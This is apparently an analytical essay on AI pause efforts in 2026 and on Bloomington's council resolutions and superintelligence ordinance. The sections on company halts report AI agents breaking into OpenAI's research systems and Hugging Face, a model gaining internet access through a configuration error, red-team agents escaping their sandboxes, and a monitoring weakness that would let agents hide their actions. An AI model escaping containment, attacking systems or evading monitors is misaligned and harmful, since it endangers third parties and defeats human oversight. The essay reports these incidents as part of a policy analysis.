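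In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it. The statement showed that company leaders took the risk seriously, at least in public, but it did not commit them to any action.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

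The Future of Life Institute appealed again on 22 October 2025, asking for a prohibition on superintelligence only, instead of a six-month pause. According to Hardin's account of the text, lifting the prohibition would require both scientific consensus and public support. The signatories did not say who would judge whether either condition had been met.

The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 signatories on the first day. Its *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* soon afterwards put the total at almost 65,000, slightly below the figure in the title. The signatories were much more politically varied than in 2023. They included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Prince Harry, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope on AI also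 signed.

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, but the executives the institute singled out were Mostaque and Peng Zhang, not the heads of those four companies. The statement had broad support outside the companies that would have to stop, and some among their staff.

The institute released a poll of 2,000 US adults alongside the statement. According to Hardin, 64 percent thought that superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 percent supported robust regulation, and 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark summarised this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The figures don't quite support that, because people who don't support the status quo may be undecided or may want rules that slow nobody down. The 64 percent figure is more relevant,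 but that option resembles the institute's own statement, and a question that also mentioned AI's medical benefits might have produced a lower number.

### Anthropic's pledge and the employees' letter

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The commitment was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links a model's capabilities to the safeguards it requires. Anthropic rewrote the policy with effect from 24 February. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that month that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

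That change matters because the old pledge was most useful in a close race. A company is most tempted to continue without safeguards when it is level with its rivals rather than far enough ahead to wait, and the new policy allows it to continue in that case.

In June, Anthropic made a public case for a collective pause. *When AI builds itself*, by co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, described how much of Anthropic's AI research its models now do. In one experiment, two researchers spent about a week on a safety problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A group of AI agents closed 97 percent, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Clark and Favaro warned that systems able to build their own successors could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

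They concluded only that the world should have "the option to slow" or temporarily pause frontier development, according to Quartz. A meaningful pause would require several well-funded laboratories to agree, and rules on what would start and end it and who would oversee it, according to Dawn. They wrote that one laboratory could stop immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" because it would only change which company was leading.

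Some academics doubt Anthropic's warning. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology says the big companies are jumping on a "hype train". Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, sees only steady progress and thinks Anthropic's figures on code show that its AI is a helpful tool.

In July, employees added their own public statement, "Pacing the Frontier". By 28 July it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The named signatories publicly expressed concern about their employers' main business, which carries more professional risk than signing as an outsider. In September, Amodei linked to the statement and adopted its phrase for his own plan.

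### What the companies stopped

By then OpenAI had halted some of its work. On 20 July it discovered that its agents had compromised its research systems, and it shut down a service it used to train models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Fortune (2026) reports that these agents had also broken into Hugging Face and four unnamed services.

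Most of the halts that followed were to reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model attempts tasks and an automated process adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. This stage is risky with agents because they practise with real tools, sometimes on networks connected to the internet. Pretraining, the earlier and more expensive stage, mostly feeds the model text and other data. The table includes one later delay to pretraining.

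| Company | Period in 2026 | What it stopped | What it continued or restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | From 20 July | Running frontier models in research clusters with code execution or internet tools | Individual workloads, once each had new controls |
| OpenAI | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Some other research |
| OpenAI | Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests |
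| Anthropic | Several weeks, disclosed around 31 August | Some training of unreleased models | Other training |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Tests of its defences |
| Anthropic | November to January at the earliest | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale internal research |

No government ordered these halts, and the companies did not coordinate them. Altman wrote in August that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to a commenter on *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*.

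The August pause led to changes in how OpenAI trains models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stricter isolation of untrusted code and an expanded automated monitor that looks for unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards. For the most serious alarms, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, which suggests that the company wanted more than good publicity.

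OpenAI overestimated how secure its systems were. About three weeks after it restarted its largest run, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training its most capable models again. During that pause, it had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents escaped from their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found and resumed training after 11 days. It said it had found no escape route that agents could easily use without its monitors detecting them.

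Outsiders had only a partial view of the repairs. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another independent safety group, reported weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

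Less is public about Anthropic's pause. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company stopped some training for several weeks after two incidents it had disclosed in late July. It revealed the pause only at the end of August, so rivals could not have matched it.

### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. He had become persuaded that companies had to slow down because AI was speeding up its own development and because, in the Hugging Face break-in, a large group of agents had attacked targets nobody had assigned. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

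Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check safety practices during training as well as in finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

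He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to study current models. His view had changed since 2023, but he still wanted a slower race rather than a moratorium.

Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk replied, "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal exercise.

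Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China and protect American dominance. Amodei's second and third steps depend on governments, so these reactions were a more serious obstacle than the brevity of Musk's reply.

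Another objection concerns who sets the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A company in that position could gain from a rule that held everyone in place. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rule, but it doesn't show that a slower pace would be a mistake.

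On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei welcomed it as support for steps like his embedded evaluators. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. None of the reported measures would itself limit how fast a company trains new models.

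### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November Anthropic disclosed a longer halt, this time to pretraining (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment. It would wait longer if this work was not good enough by January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and related work, and more than 100 others were to follow.

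Anthropic also began testing a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making the next generation more capable. This gives people some time to study the new model before it helps build its successor. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, several times longer than his company's trial.

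Amodei said that no safety incident had caused this delay, which in that respect makes it better evidence of voluntary restraint than the summer pauses. However, it is weaker evidence in that outsiders cannot check it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins.

The same critic found that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its share sale. Because a false statement there would carry legal risk, he believes Anthropic did delay something. He also notes that it released new models on 9 November, so customers had products to buy while the next training run waited. The company joined the Nasdaq ten days later and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

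Anthropic may have sacrificed more in an earlier decision. In October Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. However, this only delayed the release of a model that already existed.

Altman and Greg Brockman responded to the November essay within hours. UA.News reports that they proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass human intelligence, which would restrict its power but not stop anyone from building one.

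### Why voluntary pauses stay short

The pauses of known length ranged from 11 days to a planned six weeks or more, compared with the six months the signatories wanted in 2023. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet had to stop for years, or while a rival was about to overtake it.

In a September post on automating its research, OpenAI promised to slow or stop work on systems it could not adequately safeguard. Amodei (2026) made a similar promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Each company decides for itself whether its condition has been met, and Anthropic's policy change in February shows that a company can also rewrite the condition.

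The outside evaluators might reduce that problem if they see enough. Both companies have begun to give them access, but Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators have not received the full employee-like access they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. Even an evaluator who can report a broken promise may have no power to stop a training run.

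Companies that want to slow down together also face a legal difficulty. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would need government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. He now wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators and the waiting period, and to let authorities block the training or release of a model that fails safety standards. He says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

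Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. A pause that included China would largely remove that reason, and thezvi asks whether Amodei would support one. His other two reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, would still apply. A company that holds those views may well accept delays of a few weeks, but it is unlikely to choose an indefinite halt unless a government requires one.

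## Bloomington's resolutions of 2023 and 2026

A city council cannot order OpenAI or Anthropic to stop training a model, but it can ask Congress to stop them. In July 2023, Dave Rollo first proposed that Bloomington's council make this request, but he withdrew the proposal after about an hour of debate. He brought back a longer version in June 2026, and the council adopted it unanimously.

### The first attempt

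Rollo raised the subject in eight minutes of remarks at a council meeting on 21 June 2023, three months after the Future of Life Institute's letter. He cited Yudkowsky's article in TIME and said he might return with a resolution after the summer break, according to *If AI is going to kill us all* (2023), an opinion column in the B Square Bulletin, a local news site.

He brought the text to the council on 26 July. The Bloomington Common Council's *Resolution on the Hazards of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), numbered 23-13, would have urged elected officials at every level to understand AI and its hazards. It would have asked federal representatives to establish how serious a threat AGI posed and to consider whether people could control a system much more intelligent than themselves. Its main request was a federal moratorium on AGI development "until AGI alignment with human values and well-being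 is guaranteed". It would also have asked for international agreements so that other countries followed the same rules, and told the city clerk to send out copies.

The Bloomington Common Council's *Memo from Council Office on Resolution 23-13* (2023) states that federal representatives would have to work out how a moratorium would function. Rollo expected no direct cost to the city.

About six hours before the meeting, the council's attorney passed on a concern from Indiana University, whose main campus is in Bloomington, about "potential impacts to technology-related research funding IU receives". The B Square Bulletin reports that the university did not specify those impacts. The university sent Kirk White, its vice provost for external relations, to the meeting, but he did not speak.

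The resolution was non-binding, so it could not have cancelled a research grant. The university may have feared that sponsors would see Bloomington as hostile to AI, or that Congress would one day do what the council asked. Because the university gave no details, councilmembers could not judge how likely or how large a loss would be.

Local business leaders objected to the tone. Jen Pearl, president of the Bloomington Economic Development Corporation, told the council that the city lay on an "innovation corridor" between Indianapolis and the naval research base at Crane, and that the university had experts in AI and digital ethics. She wanted the city to work with them "rather than simply calling for a moratorium".

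John Fernandez, a former mayor who worked at The Mill, a local centre for start-ups, went further and asked Rollo to withdraw the resolution. In their emails on the afternoon of the debate (Rollo and Fernandez, 2023, *Re*), the two largely failed to address each other's points. Fernandez accepted that AI raised real problems, but worried about the message the city would send while The Mill was trying to turn research at the university's Luddy School of Informatics, Computing, and Engineering into local jobs. Rollo replied fifteen minutes before the meeting began that the resolution concerned only the existential threat from AGI, and asked whether Fernandez disagreed that alignment had to come first. The school's work on health care and climate, which Fernandez wanted to protect, mostly used a different kind of AI from the kind Rollo wanted to stop, but a company deciding where to invest might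 see the word "moratorium" and miss the distinction.

### Why the council hesitated

Councilmember Jim Sims questioned the condition for ending the moratorium, asking what it would mean to align a machine with human values when people had "already been pretty damn cruel to each other". Rollo agreed that it would be very difficult to build a machine with everyone's welfare in mind. This was a serious problem for the resolution, because the moratorium would have lasted until somebody guaranteed that. Council president Sue Sgambelluri asked how long that might take. Rollo did not know and said he was relying on experts who thought alignment was achievable.

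The minutes record the rest of the debate (Bloomington Common Council, 2023). Sims agreed with the idea but thought the text needed work and the university should be involved. Steve Volan found the resolution vague and worried more about AI systems making biased decisions. He asked whether any other local government had passed something similar, and Rollo knew of none. Volan also doubted that the state would act on the resolution when its flagship university opposed it.

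Kate Rosenbarger said she would vote against the resolution and wanted more conversations with local experts. Isabel Piedmont-Smith was undecided. Susan Sandberg was the only member besides Rollo who clearly supported it, and she mentioned writers who were losing work to AI. Rollo had not consulted the university or local technology companies before bringing the resolution because, he said, the danger was immediate.

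Rollo did not have the five of nine votes he needed, and the council unanimously let him withdraw the resolution 63 minutes after the item began. Most of the doubts were about wording, consultation and whether a city could do any good. No council member had argued that the danger was imaginary.

### The vote in 2026

By June 2026 only four of those nine members were still on the council: Rollo, Rosenbarger, Piedmont-Smith and Matt Flaherty. The new president, Isak Asare, was co-director of a cybersecurity and global policy programme at Indiana University when he ran for his seat in 2023.

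Rollo also prepared better. He presented his text to the Bloomington Commission on Sustainability and Resilience (2026) before the council met and contacted the Luddy School, which he said had researchers working on AI safety. Indiana Public Media's report on the vote mentions no objection from the university.

The council adopted Resolution 2026-10 on 10 June by nine votes to none, without amending it, according to the Bloomington Common Council's *Regular Session Memorandum* (2026). Rosenbarger and Piedmont-Smith both voted for it. The council's members did not agree on everything that evening, and split 5–4 over closing a street to cars for part of the year. AI had also become much more capable since 2023, and Anthropic had published its warning about self-improving systems six days before the vote. The memorandum lists motions and votes without the reasons for them, so it is hard to say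 which of these changes persuaded the two members.

### What changed in the text

Most of the requests stayed the same, as a comparison of the operative sections shows.

| Subject | Resolution 23-13 (withdrawn) | Resolution 2026-10 (adopted) |
|---|---|---|
| Elected officials | Section 1: understand AI and its potential hazards | Section 1: the same, "including catastrophic risk" |
| Other local governments | No request | Section 2: join Bloomington in raising awareness and developing "shared democratic safeguards" |
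| Federal inquiry | Section 2: determine the threat from AGI and whether people could control it | Section 3: the same |
| Federal moratorium | Section 3: until AGI is guaranteed to align with human values and well-being | Section 4: unless AGI is guaranteed not to present an extinction risk |
| International agreements | Section 4: ensure that other countries share and follow the rules | Section 5: the same |
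| Copies | Section 5: to state and federal officials | Section 6: the same |

The call to other local governments is the only entirely new request. It gives the resolution a purpose that does not depend on Congress, since other councils can adopt similar texts themselves. It also partly addresses Volan's doubt that one city's opinion would influence anybody.

The 2026 exit condition is narrower than the 2023 one. A system that discriminated against job applicants or manipulated voters would have failed the 2023 test even if it could never kill anyone, but it could pass the 2026 test. Read literally, the 2026 wording could also allow a system that might kill a billion people or permanently take power from everyone, provided it could not cause extinction. The council probably did not intend that, because it mentions catastrophic risk in Section 1.

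The narrower condition has the clear advantage of largely avoiding Sims's question, since people can decide whether a system could kill everyone without first settling what human values are. However, it still demands a guarantee.

The council did not carry the change into the synopsis at the end of the adopted resolution, which still describes a moratorium that lasts until the technology aligns with "human values and well-being", the 2023 condition. Indiana Public Media's report used similar wording. An official who read only the synopsis would think the council had asked for something broader than what Section 4 requests.

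The reasons changed more than the requests. The recitals, the opening "whereas" clauses that state why the council is acting, increased from eleven in 2023 to eighteen in 2026. Rollo removed those about lost jobs and misinformation and added others about recursive self-improvement, models that deceive their testers, and researchers who expect catastrophe. The 2026 text is almost entirely about losing control of AI.

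He also removed a mistake from the 2023 text, which credited researchers at Cornell University with a claim that GPT-4 was an early form of AGI. The researchers worked at Microsoft and had posted their paper on an online archive that Cornell runs.

### Do the recitals hold up?

Recitals have no legal effect, but councils use them as evidence to persuade officials. Several recitals in the 2026 resolution are not fully accurate.

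The opening recital, that AI "training capabilities" grew 300,000-fold, mislabels the figure and gives the wrong end date. The figure in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) measures the compute used in training, not what the resulting models could do. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a copy of the same analysis that includes its methods, starts the series with AlexNet, an image-recognition model that took about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days to train. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. Multiplying AlexNet's figure by 300,000 gives about 1,700 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go. OpenAI aimed only to be within a factor of two or three, so the recital's 3.43-month doubling time looks more precise than it is. The later update to the analysis added data from 1959 to 2012, so it doesn't explain the council's end date of 2019 either.

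The figure was also old when the council adopted it. OpenAI described growth of roughly tenfold a year, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. That rate is still extremely fast and would have supported the council's argument just as well.

The council's recital on when AGI may arrive cites an analysis of 9,800 predictions as indicating that AGI "may come within just the next few years". The February 2026 version of that analysis, Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity*, gave three different answers: the 2040s according to surveys of researchers, around the 2030s according to forecasting communities, and a few years according to entrepreneurs. The council cites an update from May, but unless the estimates changed greatly in those three months, it chose the earliest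 and presented it as the view of all three groups. Entrepreneurs know their own plans, but predicting that AGI will come soon may also help them sell products and attract investors.

In its recital on self-improvement, the council says that AI "will soon write all of its own code". This is plausible. Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026, and it expects people to stop writing code once AI writes it as well as they do. But the council treats writing code as the whole of recursive self-improvement, which also involves choosing which problems to work on. Anthropic's staff still made those choices in June. The company wrote that it was "not there yet" and that full recursive self-improvement was not inevitable.

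Two dates are wrong, though neither error affects the argument. One is the date of the one-sentence statement on extinction, which the council gives as 20 May 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) is dated 30 May, the date given in the resolution's own footnote. The council quotes the statement accurately.

The council dates the Statement on Superintelligence to 22 September 2025, which is understandable because the Future of Life Institute lists it under that date on its website. In its newsletter, however, the institute says it released the statement on 22 October, which fits the date of the first public signature counts. The council describes the statement's content correctly, including both conditions for lifting the prohibition.

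A third problem with dates changes the meaning of the recital about Yudkowsky. In 2023, it came directly after the recital about the open letter of that March and correctly began "in response to the Future of Life Institute's letter". In the 2026 version, Rollo inserted the two later statements between them but kept the phrase, so Yudkowsky now appears to be answering the 2025 statement. The article in the footnote is from March 2023, two and a half years before that statement.

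The last recital, which states that Anthropic "called for a global pause" on 5 June 2026, is the most important to check, because opponents could hardly dismiss the idea as outsiders' fear if a leading developer wanted everyone to stop. The council relied on an article from the news agency AFP, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (Pigman, 2026), whose headline matches the recital. The article's first sentence is milder. In the copy that Asharq Al-Awsat ran as *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development*, it says that on Thursday, which was 4 June, the company "suggested" a pause. The full headline of *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) is also strongly worded, describing the company as urging a global pause.

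Anthropic had asked only for the option of a pause. It expected to slow or pause its own work if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. It also warned that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continued could take the lead. The systems needed to detect this did not yet exist. The recital is therefore right about Anthropic's sympathies but overstates its request. A more accurate version would have been a better argument for Section 5, on international agreements, than for the moratorium in Section 4.

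### After the vote

The resolution binds no company, and its only practical effect was that the city clerk had to send out copies. None of the state and federal officials on the distribution list has to reply, hold a hearing or introduce a bill. The list includes no AI companies.

No reply from any official has been found in the city's published records or the local coverage of the vote. In November, Rollo said he had written his later ordinance because state and federal regulation was lacking, Indiana Public Media reported, so he evidently did not think the resolution had solved the problem. In September, three months after the vote, Sanders and Casar announced a federal bill that included a moratorium, but neither represents Indiana, and there is no evidence that they were responding to Bloomington.

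News coverage mentions no other council that has adopted a resolution against AGI, although a vote in a small town can easily go unreported.

### What a symbolic resolution can do

Rollo has defended resolutions of this kind before. When the council passed one in 2024 calling for a ceasefire in Gaza, he argued that a resolution serves as "a conduit to people who are in positions that can make a difference" and works better when more communities pass one (Indiana Public Media, 2024). Several dozen other US cities had called for a ceasefire by that May. Bloomington's council had also passed resolutions against the wars in Vietnam and Iraq.

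Critics think councils should spend their time on the city. At the 2023 debate, a resident, Luke Judd, told the council that resolutions were a waste of time. Mayor Thomson had said she would veto any resolution that did not directly relate to city business. She vetoed the ceasefire resolution, and the council overrode her. She signed the AGI resolution, although she could have rejected it by the same standard.

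In 2023, the B Square Bulletin columnist thought a resolution on AGI could do little harm and perhaps a little good, but deserved only a few more minutes of public time and none of the council attorneys' time. He jokingly suggested that an AI model write it, and printed a draft from ChatGPT. The draft asked officials to learn about AGI, support a moratorium and cooperate internationally, much as Rollo's version did a month later. His suggestion has some merit, because little in either of Rollo's resolutions depends on knowledge that a city council has and Congress lacks. The council's contribution is evidence that elected representatives, in this case all nine of them, care enough to vote for such a resolution.

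Evidence of that kind can accumulate, as it did during the nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s. Campaigners wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and they took the proposal to local governments, which had no power over nuclear policy. In March 1982 more than 150 town meetings in Vermont endorsed a freeze. That autumn voters approved it in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot. By late 1983 more than 370 city councils had endorsed it.

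Congress also moved toward a freeze. The House of Representatives set aside a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202 in August 1982, then passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. The local votes probably helped by showing members of Congress that the idea was popular at home. But Democrats had also gained 26 seats between the two House votes, during a deep recession, so the local votes do not fully explain the change.

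The freeze never became policy. The House resolution did not bind President Ronald Reagan, who opposed it, and the Senate did not pass it. But in 1987 Reagan signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much the campaign contributed to the treaty, compared with Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms or Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons.

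At best, hundreds of local votes and a national movement secured a non-binding vote in one house of Congress. The freeze's demand was also simpler than Bloomington's, because both governments already knew what a nuclear missile was. In October 2026, without waiting for hundreds of councils to follow, Rollo introduced an ordinance to prohibit superintelligence within Bloomington.

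## Bloomington's superintelligence ordinance and the mayor's veto

Rollo's Ordinance 2026-29 would have made it illegal to supply a superintelligent system to people or businesses in Bloomington. All seven council members present voted for it on 4 November 2026, but on 19 November Mayor Thomson announced that she would veto it.

Peter Jensen, president of the campaign group Safe AI Forever Institute, had already celebrated the ordinance two days after the vote, calling it the first law in history to ban superintelligence and urging other cities to follow. In his post, reproduced by the conservative opinion site RedState (2026), he thanked four people for expert testimony, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute.

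### What the ordinance covered

Jensen also quoted the main prohibition, which said that no person or corporation could "distribute or permit to be distributed" any superintelligence, or deploy one "into the premises of any citizen or business in our City". WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) likewise describes a ban on distribution and deployment.

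That clause does not mention development, so a company could have trained a superintelligence in Bloomington as long as nobody then supplied it to the city's residents or businesses. The word "permit" could extend liability beyond the developer, for example to an app store that listed the product. The phrase about premises seems to leave out Indiana University and the city government, which are public institutions and so neither citizens nor businesses. A court might read the phrase more broadly, but the council could have avoided the doubt by naming both.

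The part of the definition quoted by Indiana Public Media required a system to be capable of "vastly outperforming any human" in measures of intelligence and of improving itself autonomously. According to *В американском Блумингтоне вводят запрет искусственного сверхинтеллекта*, a report in the Russian tabloid Life.ru, the system would also be able to change its own algorithms and work without constant human supervision. These conditions exclude most existing software, but the quoted words do not specify which measures of intelligence count or how far a system must outperform humans.

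Rollo described the threshold differently in an interview after the vote. He said that AI was doing a growing share of AI training, that the share would soon be essentially 100 percent, and that superintelligence would appear at that point. That share would be easier to measure than intelligence, because a company can record who or what did the work. But it is a different test, since a model trained entirely by other models might still be worse than people at many tasks.

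### The penalties and the amendments

The city could have fined a distributor or deployer up to $2,500 a day for a continuing violation, or $912,500 over a full year. According to Life.ru, it could also have gone to court and referred some matters to the county prosecutor.

In a memo to his colleagues, Rollo wrote that the ordinance created no unfunded mandates or financial liability because Section 2.90.040 gave the city "complete enforcement discretion". RedState agrees that Bloomington could save money by leaving the ordinance unused. Rollo's claim about the budget was therefore reasonable, but it depended on the city being free not to enforce the ordinance.

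The council softened the measure between October and November. The B Square Bulletin had analysed the October draft and raised questions about the city's authority, enforcement and repeal.

| Provision | October draft | Version passed on 4 November |
|---|---|---|
| Systems hosted outside the city | Covered | Covered |
| Distributors and deployers | Penalties | Fines of up to $2,500 a day |
| Users | Possible fines | No fines |
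| Repeal by the city | 95 percent of eligible voters must agree | Voter requirement removed, according to Indiana Public Media |

The last row is disputed. After the vote, RedState described a two-stage test for repeal as still in force. Scientists would first have to agree that the technology was safe to 99.9999 percent certainty, and then more than 95 percent of registered voters would have to vote yes.

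Indiana Public Media is more likely to be right about the voters. Its reporter interviewed Rollo after the council voted and described the removal as a specific amendment. RedState mentions no amendments and quotes from the memo Rollo wrote before the vote, so it may have worked from the earlier draft. Neither outlet quotes the repeal clause as passed, and Indiana Public Media does not mention the 99.9999 percent test, so that test could have survived.

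The council had good reason to remove the vote. A resident who didn't vote would have counted against repeal, and roughly a third of eligible Americans don't vote even in presidential elections. RedState points out that Indiana's Home Rule Act lets a city conduct an election only where the legislature has expressly authorised one, so the city might not have been able to hold the vote anyway. The scientific test was almost as demanding as the vote, since it allowed only a one-in-a-million chance of error.

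RedState reports that the ban could expire if Indiana passed a qualifying law, and Life.ru also describes the ban as a stopgap until the state had broader safety rules. Neither explains what would qualify. If any state law on AI safety qualified, a weak one could have ended the ban without stopping anyone from selling a superintelligence.

### How the city would have applied it to one app

Suppose a company with all its servers in Oregon sells a superintelligent system through an app, and an accounting firm in Bloomington subscribes. RedState describes the ban as covering this case even if the only equipment in the city is the laptop used to open the app.

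The city would have to find out about the subscription. From outside the office, the firm's internet traffic would look much like anyone else's, and the published descriptions of the ordinance mention no duty to register a system or report its use. The city would most likely learn of it from a complaint by an employee or a competitor, or from the company's own advertising. An official who saw the app on a screen still couldn't tell which model it used, because a company can change the model without changing the app.

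Somebody would then have to test the system. City staff could buy a subscription and give the system hard problems, but to show that it vastly outperformed *any* human they would need to compare it with the best specialists in many fields. Staff at Bloomington's research university might help. The second half of the definition, self-improvement, is harder to test from outside because the evidence would mostly be in the developer's code and training records, in another state. The city would need the company's cooperation or a court order to see them. The company could also argue that it had never distributed a self-improving system, because its laboratory version rewrites itself but the copy it sells does not.

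Distribution would be easier to prove if the company had billed an address in Bloomington. The city's lawyers would decide whether to bring a case, and they would have to show that a violation was more likely than not, Indiana's usual standard for ordinances. If they won after 30 days, the company would owe at most $75,000.

The accounting firm should owe no fine, because the council removed the fines on users and Rollo said "We're not going after the users." But a firm that installs the app on every employee's computer has arguably deployed it too, so anyone enforcing the ordinance would need to distinguish using a system from deploying it.

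A cautious company might have spared the city this work by refusing customers in Bloomington. Companies sometimes withdraw a service from a place whose laws they dislike, and a town of this size would be a small loss. That would be most likely if the company already called its product superintelligent, though the ordinance would have given it a reason to avoid the word.

### Rollo's case for the ordinance

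Rollo accepted that the city could not currently enforce the ban, since experts disagree about what superintelligence is and when it will arrive. Inside INdiana Business' *Bloomington council approves restrictions on hypothetical artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the measure as preventive. Such a law is not absurd in itself. California banned human cloning for five years in 1997, when nobody had cloned a person. But a court would have found it much easier to recognise a cloned child than a superintelligence.

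The ordinance could not have directly protected Bloomington from the danger Rollo fears most, because a system that escaped human control in Oregon could harm people in Indiana even if nobody there subscribed to it. The ordinance's value to residents therefore depended almost entirely on how other governments responded.

Rollo mainly argued that a "quilt work of hundreds of cities" with the same prohibition would force lawmakers at higher levels to take the subject seriously. The fines would still be modest. If 300 cities copied the ordinance and each collected the maximum every day for a year, they would take about $274 million, roughly a third of one percent of what Anthropic raised in its share sale. But a company would also have to deal with 300 sets of officials and perhaps 300 slightly different definitions. Rollo's argument has some force because businesses in that position often ask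 a state or Congress for a single rule.

Rollo's strategy of getting higher levels of government to act has two difficulties. An ordinance that no city can enforce puts little burden on companies, so until superintelligence exists the pressure would be mostly political, as it was with Bloomington's earlier resolutions. Companies could also ask for a single rule that stops cities from regulating AI without replacing their regulations, which would be the opposite of what Rollo wants.

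He also argued that local laws could create grounds for injunctive relief (a court order to do or stop doing something) and that people could use them to sue AI companies for harm. An injunction could matter more than the fine, because a rich company can treat $2,500 a day as a business expense but risks much heavier penalties for contempt if it defies a court order. But a resident who sued would face the same problems of proof as the city, with less money, and would have to convince a court that the ordinance gave individuals a right to sue. Even a successful case might stop the company only from supplying Bloomington.

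Rollo believed the city had authority to act because no state or federal law covered the subject. The absence of such a law does not establish that Indiana law and the Constitution permit the ordinance, and Thomson also had doubts about whether they do.

### "A pointless ordinance"

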